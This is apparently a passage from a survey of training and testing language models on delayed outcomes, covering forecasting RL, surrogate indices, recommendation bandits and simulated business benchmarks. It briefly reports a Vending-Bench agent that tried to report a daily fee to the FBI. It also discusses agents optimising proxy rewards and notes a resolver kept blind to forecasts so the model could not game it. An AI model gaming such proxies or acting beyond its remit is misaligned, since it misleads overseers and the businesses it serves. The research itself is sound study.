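Researchers usually report the Brier score as a loss, so lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. They also report the expected calibration error, which they compute by grouping forecasts by probability, comparing each group's average forecast with how often the events happened, and averaging the gaps. If events with forecasts around 80% happen 65% of the time, that group's gap is 0.15.

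### Training on events that have already resolved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score of that probability. The events had already resolved, so the reward was available immediately.

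Standard GRPO made the model overconfident because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores 0.01 better. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores 0.19 worse. On average it loses $0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.01$, so training should discourage it. But after the division, the higher-scoring forecast gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The 100% forecast now gains $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

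With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese and English or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. The most accurate method in their comparison was ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

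*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score and a larger model, Qwen3-32B. An automated pipeline wrote questions from news published before a cutoff date. The model being trained, the predictor, received only information from before the cutoff. A separate model, the resolver, used later sources to determine whether the event had happened. The resolver never received the forecasts, so the predictor couldn't earn reward by influencing the resolver's answer. Training used 5,120 questions with four forecasts each, and GRPO without the division.

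| Test and model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,265 Polymarket questions: 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 Metaculus questions: Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
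| 500 generated questions: Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Scores are comparable only within the same test. On questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the untrained Qwen3-32B did barely better than always answering 50%. Training reduced its Brier score by 27%, while taking the median of seven untrained forecasts reduced it by only 3%. In the Polymarket study, training with ReMax alone on 10,000 questions gave a Brier score of 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

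Some of these gains may come from less extreme forecasts rather than better knowledge. A model that gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.33. If it gave them all 60%, it would score 0.24 without knowing any more about which ones will happen. A betting simulation is better evidence that the Polymarket model had learned something useful. The model bought one share on each question at the market price plus a cent for costs, and made \$52 on an outlay of \$433. Almost all the profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where prices strongly favored one outcome, the model did no better than chance. But o1 also made \$39, so the training can account for only part of the profit.

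### Keeping the answers out

Training on past events works only if the model makes its predictions without access to the outcomes. Xu et al. warn that a model may already have learned an outcome from its pretraining data. *Future-as-Label* therefore used only events that resolved after the base model's knowledge cutoff. News searches can also return articles with the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to check the headlines for information from the future and removed the affected test questions.

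The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose that in January, 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen before the end of the year, and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A developer who collects resolved questions at the end of June finds about ten, all answered yes. To avoid this bias, Turtel and colleagues restricted their test to questions whose original closing date had passed.

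They also trained on each question only once, in chronological order. A model that sees a question again after learning the outcome can memorise the answer, and they report severe overfitting from repeated passes. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved. *Future-as-Label* instead split training from testing by forecast date, at the end of January 2025. Its forecasts looked up to several weeks ahead, so some training outcomes could have come from February, after the date of the first test forecasts. If the questions were related, a little information could have leaked into the test.

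Even without leaks, a single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. When an event with a 10% chance happens, training rewards the forecasts that gave it a high probability and whatever reasoning produced them. These errors average out over many events, but Xu et al. warn that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalise the result.

### Training on events that have not happened yet

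*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that waits for real outcomes, which can't leak beforehand because they don't exist yet. The system repeats the same loop every day.

1. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes/no questions. It filters these and keeps 500 from a range of subjects.
2. At 20:00 the model makes four forecasts for each question, and has to search the web at least once for each. The system stores the searches, the results and the probabilities.
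3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened and fills in the negative Brier score for each stored forecast.
4. GRPO updates the model on the completed records.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day across most subjects. The models also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But that comparison used at most 50 questions a day, and daily scores on this benchmark vary widely. One unchanged agent scored anywhere from 29 to 65.

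The models could also consult prediction markets during their searches. A model that learns to copy the market price would forecast well without learning much about judging evidence. Han and colleagues leave this question to future work.

About 36% of the outcomes were not available the following evening, and the system discarded those questions. At that rate, eight days of questions leave about 2,600 for training. If postponed or slow events differ from the rest, the training data won't reflect the difference.

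By the time an outcome arrives, training may also have changed the policy that made the forecast. In FutureWorld, each day's forecasts are scheduled to start half an hour before the update from the previous day's outcomes, so the policy may have been updated once by the time a forecast is rewarded. One update probably matters little, but with a six-week delay, daily training would have made about 40 updates before the reward arrived.

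Policy-gradient methods can partly correct for this by weighting each stored action by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. But these ratios multiply over a long task. If each of 50 actions is now 0.9 times as likely as before, the whole run is only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$ as likely, so it contains little information about the current policy. GRPO instead applies a separate ratio to each token and limits its effect, which keeps updates stable but doesn't correct for situations that the new policy would reach and the old one didn't. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the policy unchanged until the outcomes arrive, but this makes learning slow.

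### Late outcomes without a chain of actions

An easier solution for forecasts is to have the current model forecast the old event again from the information available at the time. This works because a forecast rarely affects its own outcome, though a widely published forecast of a bank run might. For the same reason, a group of forecasts of one event can be scored against the same outcome. If a surprising event raises or lowers all their scores, comparing them removes much of the noise.

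Neither advantage carries over to an agent that changes what happens. If an agent advises a customer to repair a machine, nobody observes what would have happened if the customer had replaced it. The outcomes of four conversations with four customers also depend on luck, not only on the quality of the advice. Forecasting is a one-shot setting with a late score. FutureWorld's agents take several steps, but their searches affect only the forecast, and GRPO gives all of a run's search queries the same credit. These experiments show that models can learn from real outcomes, but not that they can work out which of fifty earlier decisions caused an outcome.

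### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Waiting is impractical when outcomes take years. Doctors have long used surrogates, such as the size of a tumour as a stand-in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two datasets. In a recent experiment, researchers know who received a treatment ($W = 1$) and who didn't ($W = 0$), and have early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$, but not the late outcome $Y$. An older dataset contains $S$, $X$ and $Y$, but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older data predict:

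$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x,\, \text{older data}].$$

If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

$$\hat\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0].$$

With a simple linear index, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the effects on each early measurement, each multiplied by that measurement's weight. If a programme raises a test score by 3 points, and each point predicts \$200 more in yearly earnings, the estimated effect is \$600 a year.

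The estimate is correct under three assumptions.

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background characteristics, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** once we know someone's early measurements and background, knowing whether they received the treatment tells us nothing more about their late outcome.
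- **Comparability:** people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

The two datasets can't be used to test surrogacy or comparability, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore used a case where the answer was known. In the 1980s, a California programme called GAIN helped people on welfare find work, and researchers followed participants for nine years. The Riverside experiment had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. GAIN raised average employment there over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the late outcomes in Riverside and used 13,725 people from three other places as the older dataset.

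| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

GAIN had its largest effect in the first few years, so assuming that the early effect would last gives far too high an estimate. The index was based on how strongly early employment predicted later employment in the other places, and with a year and a half of data it came close to the true effect.

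The test is a little easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Those quarters account for $11.7 \times 6/36 \approx 2$ of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the rest. Researchers also needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogates that researchers have checked against long-term outcomes, so that future job programmes could use the six-quarter index.

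Athey and colleagues then restored the hidden data to test the assumptions. With six quarters of early measurements, the surrogacy assumption passed its test but comparability failed, since late outcomes in Riverside were somewhat worse than the index predicted. A constant error of this kind cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's, but an error that depends on the early measurements doesn't, and it can distort the estimated effect more when the treatment changes those measurements more. Without the comparability assumption, the data would be consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

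### When reminders raise activity

Suppose a subscription service finds that 60% of users who are active in their first week stay for a year, compared with 20% of the rest. Half of its users are active in their first week, so $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$ stay for a year. The service then starts sending reminders, and the share of users active in their first week rises to 70%. The surrogate index predicts retention of $0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%$.

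But suppose the reminders increased activity without changing anyone's reasons to stay. Users who would have been active anyway still stay 60% of the time. The 20% of users who opened the app only because of a reminder stay 20% of the time, as they would have without it.

| Group | Share of users | Chance of staying | Users who stay, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active anyway | 50% | 60% | 30 |
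| Active because of a reminder | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Not active | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| All | 100% | 40% | 40 |

Overall retention is still 40%, but among active users it has fallen from 60% to $34/70 \approx 49\%$, so the old relationship between activity and retention no longer holds. Surrogacy fails, because an active user who received reminders is less likely to stay than an active user who didn't. Comparability also fails, because the older data predate the reminders.

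The state "active" is incomplete because it leaves out the user's interest in the service, which affects whether they stay. Activity was a good sign of interest only while interested people were the ones who opened the app. The reminders changed which users became active, and therefore the chance that an active user would stay for a year. If the state recorded interest directly, the chance of staying from each state would be the same before and after the reminders, but for an agent that can't see interest, the transition probabilities have changed.

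Training an agent on the surrogate makes the error worse. The agent receives $60\% - 20\% = 40$ points of predicted retention for each user it makes active, although the true gain is zero. If it sends reminders until everyone is active, predicted retention rises to 60% while actual retention is still at most 40%. If the reminders annoy people, activity rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The learned critics and process reward models discussed earlier have the same risk when training replaces the real outcome with a prediction.

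Adding measurements can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without raising interest in the product. Measuring how long people then spend on the website reveals some of the difference. The service could similarly count only visits that no reminder prompted. But even if the early measurements capture every route by which a treatment affects the outcome, the index can be wrong if something unobserved, such as interest, affects both the measurements and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes this point and proposes an index that is more robust to the problem, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also addresses. Newer work still starts from the original assumptions, including *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), which studies long-term effects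 across many experiments.

### Learning before the reward is complete

Recommendation services have large amounts of data on early signals and late outcomes. Spotify used to choose some podcast recommendations by predicting whether a user would listen immediately. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how Spotify extended this method to longer-term goals and tested the change in two A/B tests. In later work, Spotify reports substantial benefits from optimising for engagement over 60 days.

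A reward based on 60 days of listening can't yet be measured for a podcast released last week. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by predicting the reward and updating the prediction as listening data arrive. A second *Impatient Bandits* paper (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical analysis and an A/B test.

The first is a Bayesian filter, which starts from how past shows performed and revises its estimate for a new show every day. Suppose past shows averaged 10 days of listening per user over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days between shows. Suppose also that a show's first-week results correlate at 0.8 with its 60-day results. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, its expected 60-day result is $10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 13.2$ days, with a remaining standard deviation of $4 \times \sqrt{1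 - 0.8^2} = 2.4$ days. Without early signals, the standard deviation would stay at 4 days until the first users reached day 60.

The second part, Thompson sampling, uses this uncertainty to choose recommendations. The algorithm draws a random value from the current probability distribution for each show's result and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with no data yet, an expected result of 11 days and an uncertainty of 4 would get a higher draw than the show above about 32% of the time. It therefore gets enough listeners for the algorithm to estimate how good it is.

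Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes good decisions even before any full reward arrives, provided that the early signals are informative enough, as measured by the mutual information between the partial listening records and the eventual rewards. Unlike a fixed surrogate index, the filter treats early signals as imperfect evidence and replaces them with the actual 60-day results when those arrive. If reminders inflated early listening, the filter would overrate the affected shows at first but correct its estimates after two months.

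The A/B test compared recommendations with and without the gradual feedback, and Zhang and colleagues report a significant benefit from using it. Spotify now uses the idea in a system that serves hundreds of millions of people. But the model gives each user one recommendation and assumes that recommendations to other users don't affect the result. Like the forecasting experiments, it handles a late reward for a single decision rather than a chain of them.

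### How often early signals mislead

Several companies have compared early predictions with later outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers to target, then measured their revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index estimated the effect of an earlier intervention about as well as the actual revenue did. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months was not detectably better than the existing policy.

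*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested whether a surrogate index computed from two weeks of data would lead Netflix to the same decisions as two months of data. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive result after two months. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the changes that had such a result. Agreement rates can make a surrogate look better than it is. If one change in ten has a significant positive result after two months, these figures mean that the two methods agree about 95% of the time, but a company that never launched anything would agree with the two-month results 90% of the time.

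Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, and that the early value of the target metric itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. But the size of an effect can change a lot, and some signs do reverse:

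| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Up 2.5% |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Above the control group after a year |
| Facebook ranked posts without some quality signals | Activity up after a month | Down after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Up after three months |

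The Facebook notification experiment is nearly the reverse of the reminder example. A system trained on time spent in the first weeks would have learned to send more notifications. One participant described the same danger with surrogates, where a company finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and then sends a notification every seven days.

Participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user data. In the reminder example, an experiment would show that reminders raise activity by 20 points without raising retention, so the company would learn to ignore activity caused by reminders. Experiments that improved the content might show that activity does predict retention. A surrogate therefore works best for changes like those it was learned from, and may be less reliable when a policy finds a new way to raise activity.

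Chance differences between groups can also distort what researchers learn from experiments. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will look better on both early and late measures, even when the treatment does nothing. Across many experiments with small effects, this creates a false correlation between early and late results. Researchers can remove it by randomly splitting each experiment's users, then measuring early effects in one half and late effects in the other.

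### What company studies leave unverified

An A/B test measures how real people respond to a new policy, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides how they respond. The test can therefore catch a change in behaviour that no one thought to simulate, but only if it runs long enough. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate.

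Outsiders can check little of this evidence. Spotify kept its podcast data confidential, and McDonald and colleagues released only code and synthetic data. Companies also choose which results to publish. Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and they end clearly harmful ones especially quickly. As a result, there is less long-term evidence on harmful changes, which matter most when the concern is a misleading reward.

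The forecasting studies are easier to check in some respects. *Future-as-Label* released its training data and model, and Han and colleagues cite a separate group that also improved a model's forecasts by training it on resolved questions with the Brier score. The events are public, so anyone can look up whether a forecast was right.

The late outcomes in the company studies are also imperfect measures of whether customers benefit. Retention, revenue and hours of listening measure what the business wants. If a study measures only retention or revenue, a subscriber who stays because cancelling is difficult counts as a success, and waiting a year for the result would not reveal the problem.

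## Frontier models and delayed consequences in simulated businesses

A forecast or a podcast recommendation is a single decision with a late result. A business owner makes decisions every day, and each one affects the demand, cash and information available for the next. Suppose a grocer orders 10 crates of broccoli and sells out by noon. The sales record shows 10 crates, although customers would have bought 20. If the grocer uses the record to decide the next order, the shelf is empty again the next afternoon, and the record still shows 10. Buying 10 more crates nearby at a high price would keep customers happy, but it might leave the grocer without enough cash for the next wholesale order.

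Simulated businesses let researchers test language models on decisions with delayed consequences without waiting months or risking real money. In most of these tests, researchers give an existing model instructions and tools but don't train it on the task. A poor result therefore shows how the model behaves with those instructions, not what it could learn from a reward for the final profit.

### From a vending machine to a software company

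*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a simple business. The agent has \$500 and a vending machine that costs \$2 a day, and it orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with \$2,218 on average, compared with \$844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In one failed run, the model tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, treated the business as finished, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. Such breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up. The models tested are now long out of date, and later benchmarks are harder.

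*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has the agent run a software company for 500 days while customers' preferences drift, the economy goes through cycles, and a competitor raises the quality that customers expect. Each of 16 models had three runs, starting each with \$1 million. Only Claude Fable 5 (\$12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol (\$11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 (\$2.4 million) made money in their best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two.

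A simple rule with fixed prices ended with \$15.8 million. The comparison favours the rule because the researchers tuned its settings in the simulator, while the models had no practice. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the changing market accounts for a good part of the difficulty.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, based partly on real sales records. Only two of seven models kept it open for 180 days. Even in their best runs, both ended below the starting budget of 30,000, GPT-5.5 with 24,351 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121. A rule with access to hidden data reached 131,510.

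The agents could see a supplier's price immediately but its quality only later, through returns and reviews. Across all runs, they chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 looked up all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, yet its prices were on average 18% away from the estimated best price, compared with 2% for the rule.

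### Noticing a problem and acting on it

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that the final balance in tests of this kind reveals little about why an agent did badly. The agent may have misunderstood the situation, or understood it and still done the wrong thing.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, measured the two separately. Their agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. It gets only indirect signs of trouble with demand, suppliers, freight prices, the port, product quality or the Suez Canal. It has to explain every order in writing, which shows what it believed at the time. The skill score compares the agent's total cost with the costs of two other policies:

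$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The rule restocks to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. The reference is a program that gets the same information as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and picks the cheapest response. In one scenario, the rule cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, so the model's skill was $562/2169 = 0.26$.

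| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but two of them did worse than the rule that ignores every warning. Some responses were too weak and others too strong. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion but then stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units in transit as available stock, though many of them were held up by the congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection that it was still paying for it long after the canal reopened.

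The reference program knows the true probability of each problem, while the models get only a description in words, so missing knowledge may explain part of the gap. The hidden problems also follow the same course whatever the agent does. STOCKTAKE therefore tests how agents respond to outside events, not whether they recognise the effects of their own earlier decisions.

### The SMB Bench wholesaler

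In SMB Bench, the agent's decisions change how other people behave later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts the agent in charge of buying for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for one 90-day quarter. The business sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. Each morning begins a new conversation, so the agent knows about earlier days only from its notes and the business records.

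The agent orders from suppliers and can switch on shortfall cover for an account. If stock runs out, cover automatically buys the missing goods on the local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Each of six businesses comes in three versions:

- **Normal:** short deliveries have no effect on later orders.
- **Customer loss:** accounts that receive short deliveries order less over the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short cost two-thirds of an account's volume.
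- **Supplier shock:** accounts react in the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier is late or cancels more often.

On the first morning, the agent sees the same information in all three versions, but the right decision may differ. Suppose a restaurant orders 10 crates a week and the wholesaler always delivers one too few. A crate sells for \$15 and costs \$10 wholesale or \$25 locally. If the agent buys the missing crate locally, it loses \$10 on that crate and earns \$45 on the other nine, which comes to \$35 a week, or \$455 over 13 weeks. If it leaves the order one crate short, it earns \$45 a week, or \$585 over a normal quarter. In a customer-loss quarter, leaving the order short earns \$45 a week for only three weeks. Orders then fall to 3.3 crates a week, worth about \$17, and the quarter's total is about \$302.

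Profit is the reward in both versions, and only the transition dynamics differ. The agent has to infer them from its customers' orders.

The final score is the change in the value of the business, minus the estimated losses over the next 28 days from any accounts that have reduced their orders by the end. Without this deduction, an agent could save money by neglecting its customers in the last few weeks.

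### Sixteen models against a fixed rule

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks. Five of the 864 runs ended in technical errors, leaving 859. They mainly compare the models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past 14 days and orders from the cheapest supplier, adding a small buffer. The table shows average profit per quarter for the rule and some of the models.

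| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Customer loss and supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$7,749 | \$10,145 | \$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | \$7,703 | \$9,346 | \$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$7,275 | \$12,545 | \$4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | \$6,412 | \$10,051 | \$4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$907 | \$9,401 | −\$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −\$4,722 | \$5,711 | −\$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −\$8,667 | −\$117 | −\$12,942 |

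Only the first three models beat the rule on average, and none did so in every run. A scripted policy based on wholesalers' usual practices earned \$10,795, more than any model. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the rule in normal quarters but lost money when short deliveries had consequences.

For nine of the models, the researchers also compared the agents' notes with their actions. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent noted a demand forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. This could have been sensible caution with goods that spoil, so the researchers tested whether larger orders would have helped the business. They found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had run short and noted that it should order more, but the agents raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers reran these episodes with the orders from the notes, the value of the business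 rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The gap was wider for lost customers. The nine models played 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. It both wrote this and covered all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 of the 323 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but didn't act on it in time in any of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on cover until day 71.

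The 3.7% figure understates how often agents protected their customers. Gemini 4 Argon covered every account by day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters, and GPT-6 Astra covered most of them, so these agents had little left to discover or change. The notes and reasoning summaries are also incomplete, so an agent may have recognised the cause without writing it down.

The 21.4% is far below the 84% to 88% in STOCKTAKE, where the agent only had to recognise trouble from signs on its weekly dashboard. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figures suggest that agents find it harder to trace a problem back to their own decisions than to notice one. In the clearest success, Gemini 4 Argon had covered only two accounts. On day 10, it saw that those two were still ordering as before while the other four had cut their orders by about half, and it covered those four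 the same morning.

The matched versions also help distinguish a response to losing customers from a general habit. After day 14, none of the 15 models with suitable data increased the share of orders under cover clearly more in customer-loss quarters than in normal quarters, where short deliveries did no lasting harm. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, raised the share by 13 percentage points between days 14 and 88 in customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in normal quarters, so the 13-point rise is weak evidence that it learned from losing customers.

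### Training from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a better buyer from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Of the six businesses, they used four for training, one for development and one for the final test. The simulator calculates the profit, so the experiment uses no learned reward model. It tests whether training on a known but delayed outcome can improve a policy.

Their first attempt rewarded one daily decision, how many onions to order when stockouts had hidden some of the demand. The daily score rose, but profit over 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other stores. Orders affect one another because products on the same truck share a minimum order, stock bought today can spoil later in the week, and every purchase uses the same cash. The daily score failed as a surrogate for profit, much as app activity did for retention in the reminder example.

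Copying successful buyers didn't work either. An older Qwen model trained on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs became much better at predicting such actions. But when it took over businesses on day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because of malformed commands, and never beat the original buyer. The archives omit the models' private reasoning, which may be why copying their actions failed.

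The approach that worked better used the archived runs as starting points.

1. The algorithm picks a run by a frontier model and a morning between days 60 and 85. It replays the recorded actions up to that morning, which restores the stock, cash and customers exactly.
2. Qwen plays the rest of the quarter four times. All four continuations face the same future random events as the archived run.
3. A continuation gets a reward of 1 if it finishes without a breakdown and the quarter ends with more profit than in the archived run. Otherwise it gets 0.
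4. The algorithm compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$ and makes the actions in winning continuations more likely:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}.$$

If one continuation in four wins, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −1. If all four win or all four lose, every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. Because the continuations share a starting point, decisions before the chosen morning can't affect the comparison. But every action in a continuation, which can last up to 30 mornings, gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which decision mattered.

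These four continuations started from the same morning in a supplier-shock quarter:

| Continuation | Wholesale orders, first three days | Short deliveries | Profit compared with archived run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | +\$907 | +1 |
| Second | 956 kg | 30 kg | +\$748 | +1 |
| Third, switched cover off | 667 kg | 110 kg | −\$94 | −1 |
| Fourth, ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60 kg | −\$105 | −1 |

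The reward of 0 or 1 discards information, since missing the target by \$94 counts the same as a complete breakdown. Using dollars as the reward keeps this information but caused a different problem. A continuation that broke down scored about −\$65,000. Suppose one breaks down and the other three each lose \$20,000. The dollar method subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score, so in thousands of dollars each survivor gets

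$$-20 - \frac{-20 - 20 - 65}{3} = +15.$$

Training then strongly encourages whatever the survivors did, even if all three did worse than the archived buyer. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, all four score 0, so training changes nothing.

Over four updates from the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the simpler reward. The dollar-trained model also wrote longer and longer outputs, which made it more likely to exceed the length limit. Bansal and colleagues say the reward for surviving is a plausible cause. The two methods scaled their advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using 0 and 1 as rewards.

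### Results on the sixth business

The training run was small, with four updates of 16 continuations each. The researchers tested the model on the sixth business before and after training. Both tests used the same instructions and lasted 12 quarters.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −\$5,984 | −\$4,495 |
| Times the agent withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
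| Quarters with a loss above \$10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| All accounts covered on the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognised that stockouts hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Average profit improved by \$1,489, with a standard error of \$1,133. The approximate 95% interval runs from a decrease of about \$700 to an increase of about \$3,700, so the improvement could be due to chance. Severe losses fell from 25% to 8% of quarters, a difference of only two quarters. All four quarters with severe losses were supplier shocks.

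The model followed its protection policy more consistently after training, but it had been given the policy in the test instructions rather than discovering it from the rewards. The instructions described how leading buyers cover every account from the first day and seldom switch cover off, advice the researchers had derived from the training businesses. One bad quarter may also explain much of the change. Before training, the agent misread one onion order and switched cover off 31 times in two days. If each counts as a withdrawal of protection, they make up nearly half of the total of about 70.

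On the fifth business, better instructions made a much larger difference than training. They raised average profit from −\$8,599 to \$1,216, partly by preventing breakdowns. Training then raised it to \$2,419, but that gain depended on one breakdown before training, which counted as a \$25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the trained model earned \$859 less than the untrained one, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

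### Stock, suppliers and cash

In the sixth business, the trained model protected its customers by spending \$11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with \$4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Buying locally cost 2.54 times the wholesale price, which added about \$7,200 to the trained model's quarterly spending. Yet almost 90% of its emergency spending came after a wholesaler had offered suitable goods on credit and the model hadn't bought them in time.

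Another instruction probably contributed to this. It told the agent to stock no more than it could sell before a product's shop price dropped. For 12 of the 20 products, the price dropped after two days, although they stayed usable for at least a week. The agent held an average of 0.89 days of stock, while deliveries took 1.32 days, so it kept running out before new goods arrived. Larger orders would have risked some markdowns, but spoilage cost only \$488 per quarter, and restaurants paid the full contract price anyway.

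The low stock also made it hard to leave a failing supplier. In the fifth business, another supplier offered credit and next-day delivery, and the agent reduced the failing supplier's share of orders from 64% to 47%. In the sixth, the reliable suppliers that offered credit took two days to deliver. The agent recorded that the failing supplier cancelled 15% to 20% of its cases, but that supplier's share of orders still rose from 67% to 75%.

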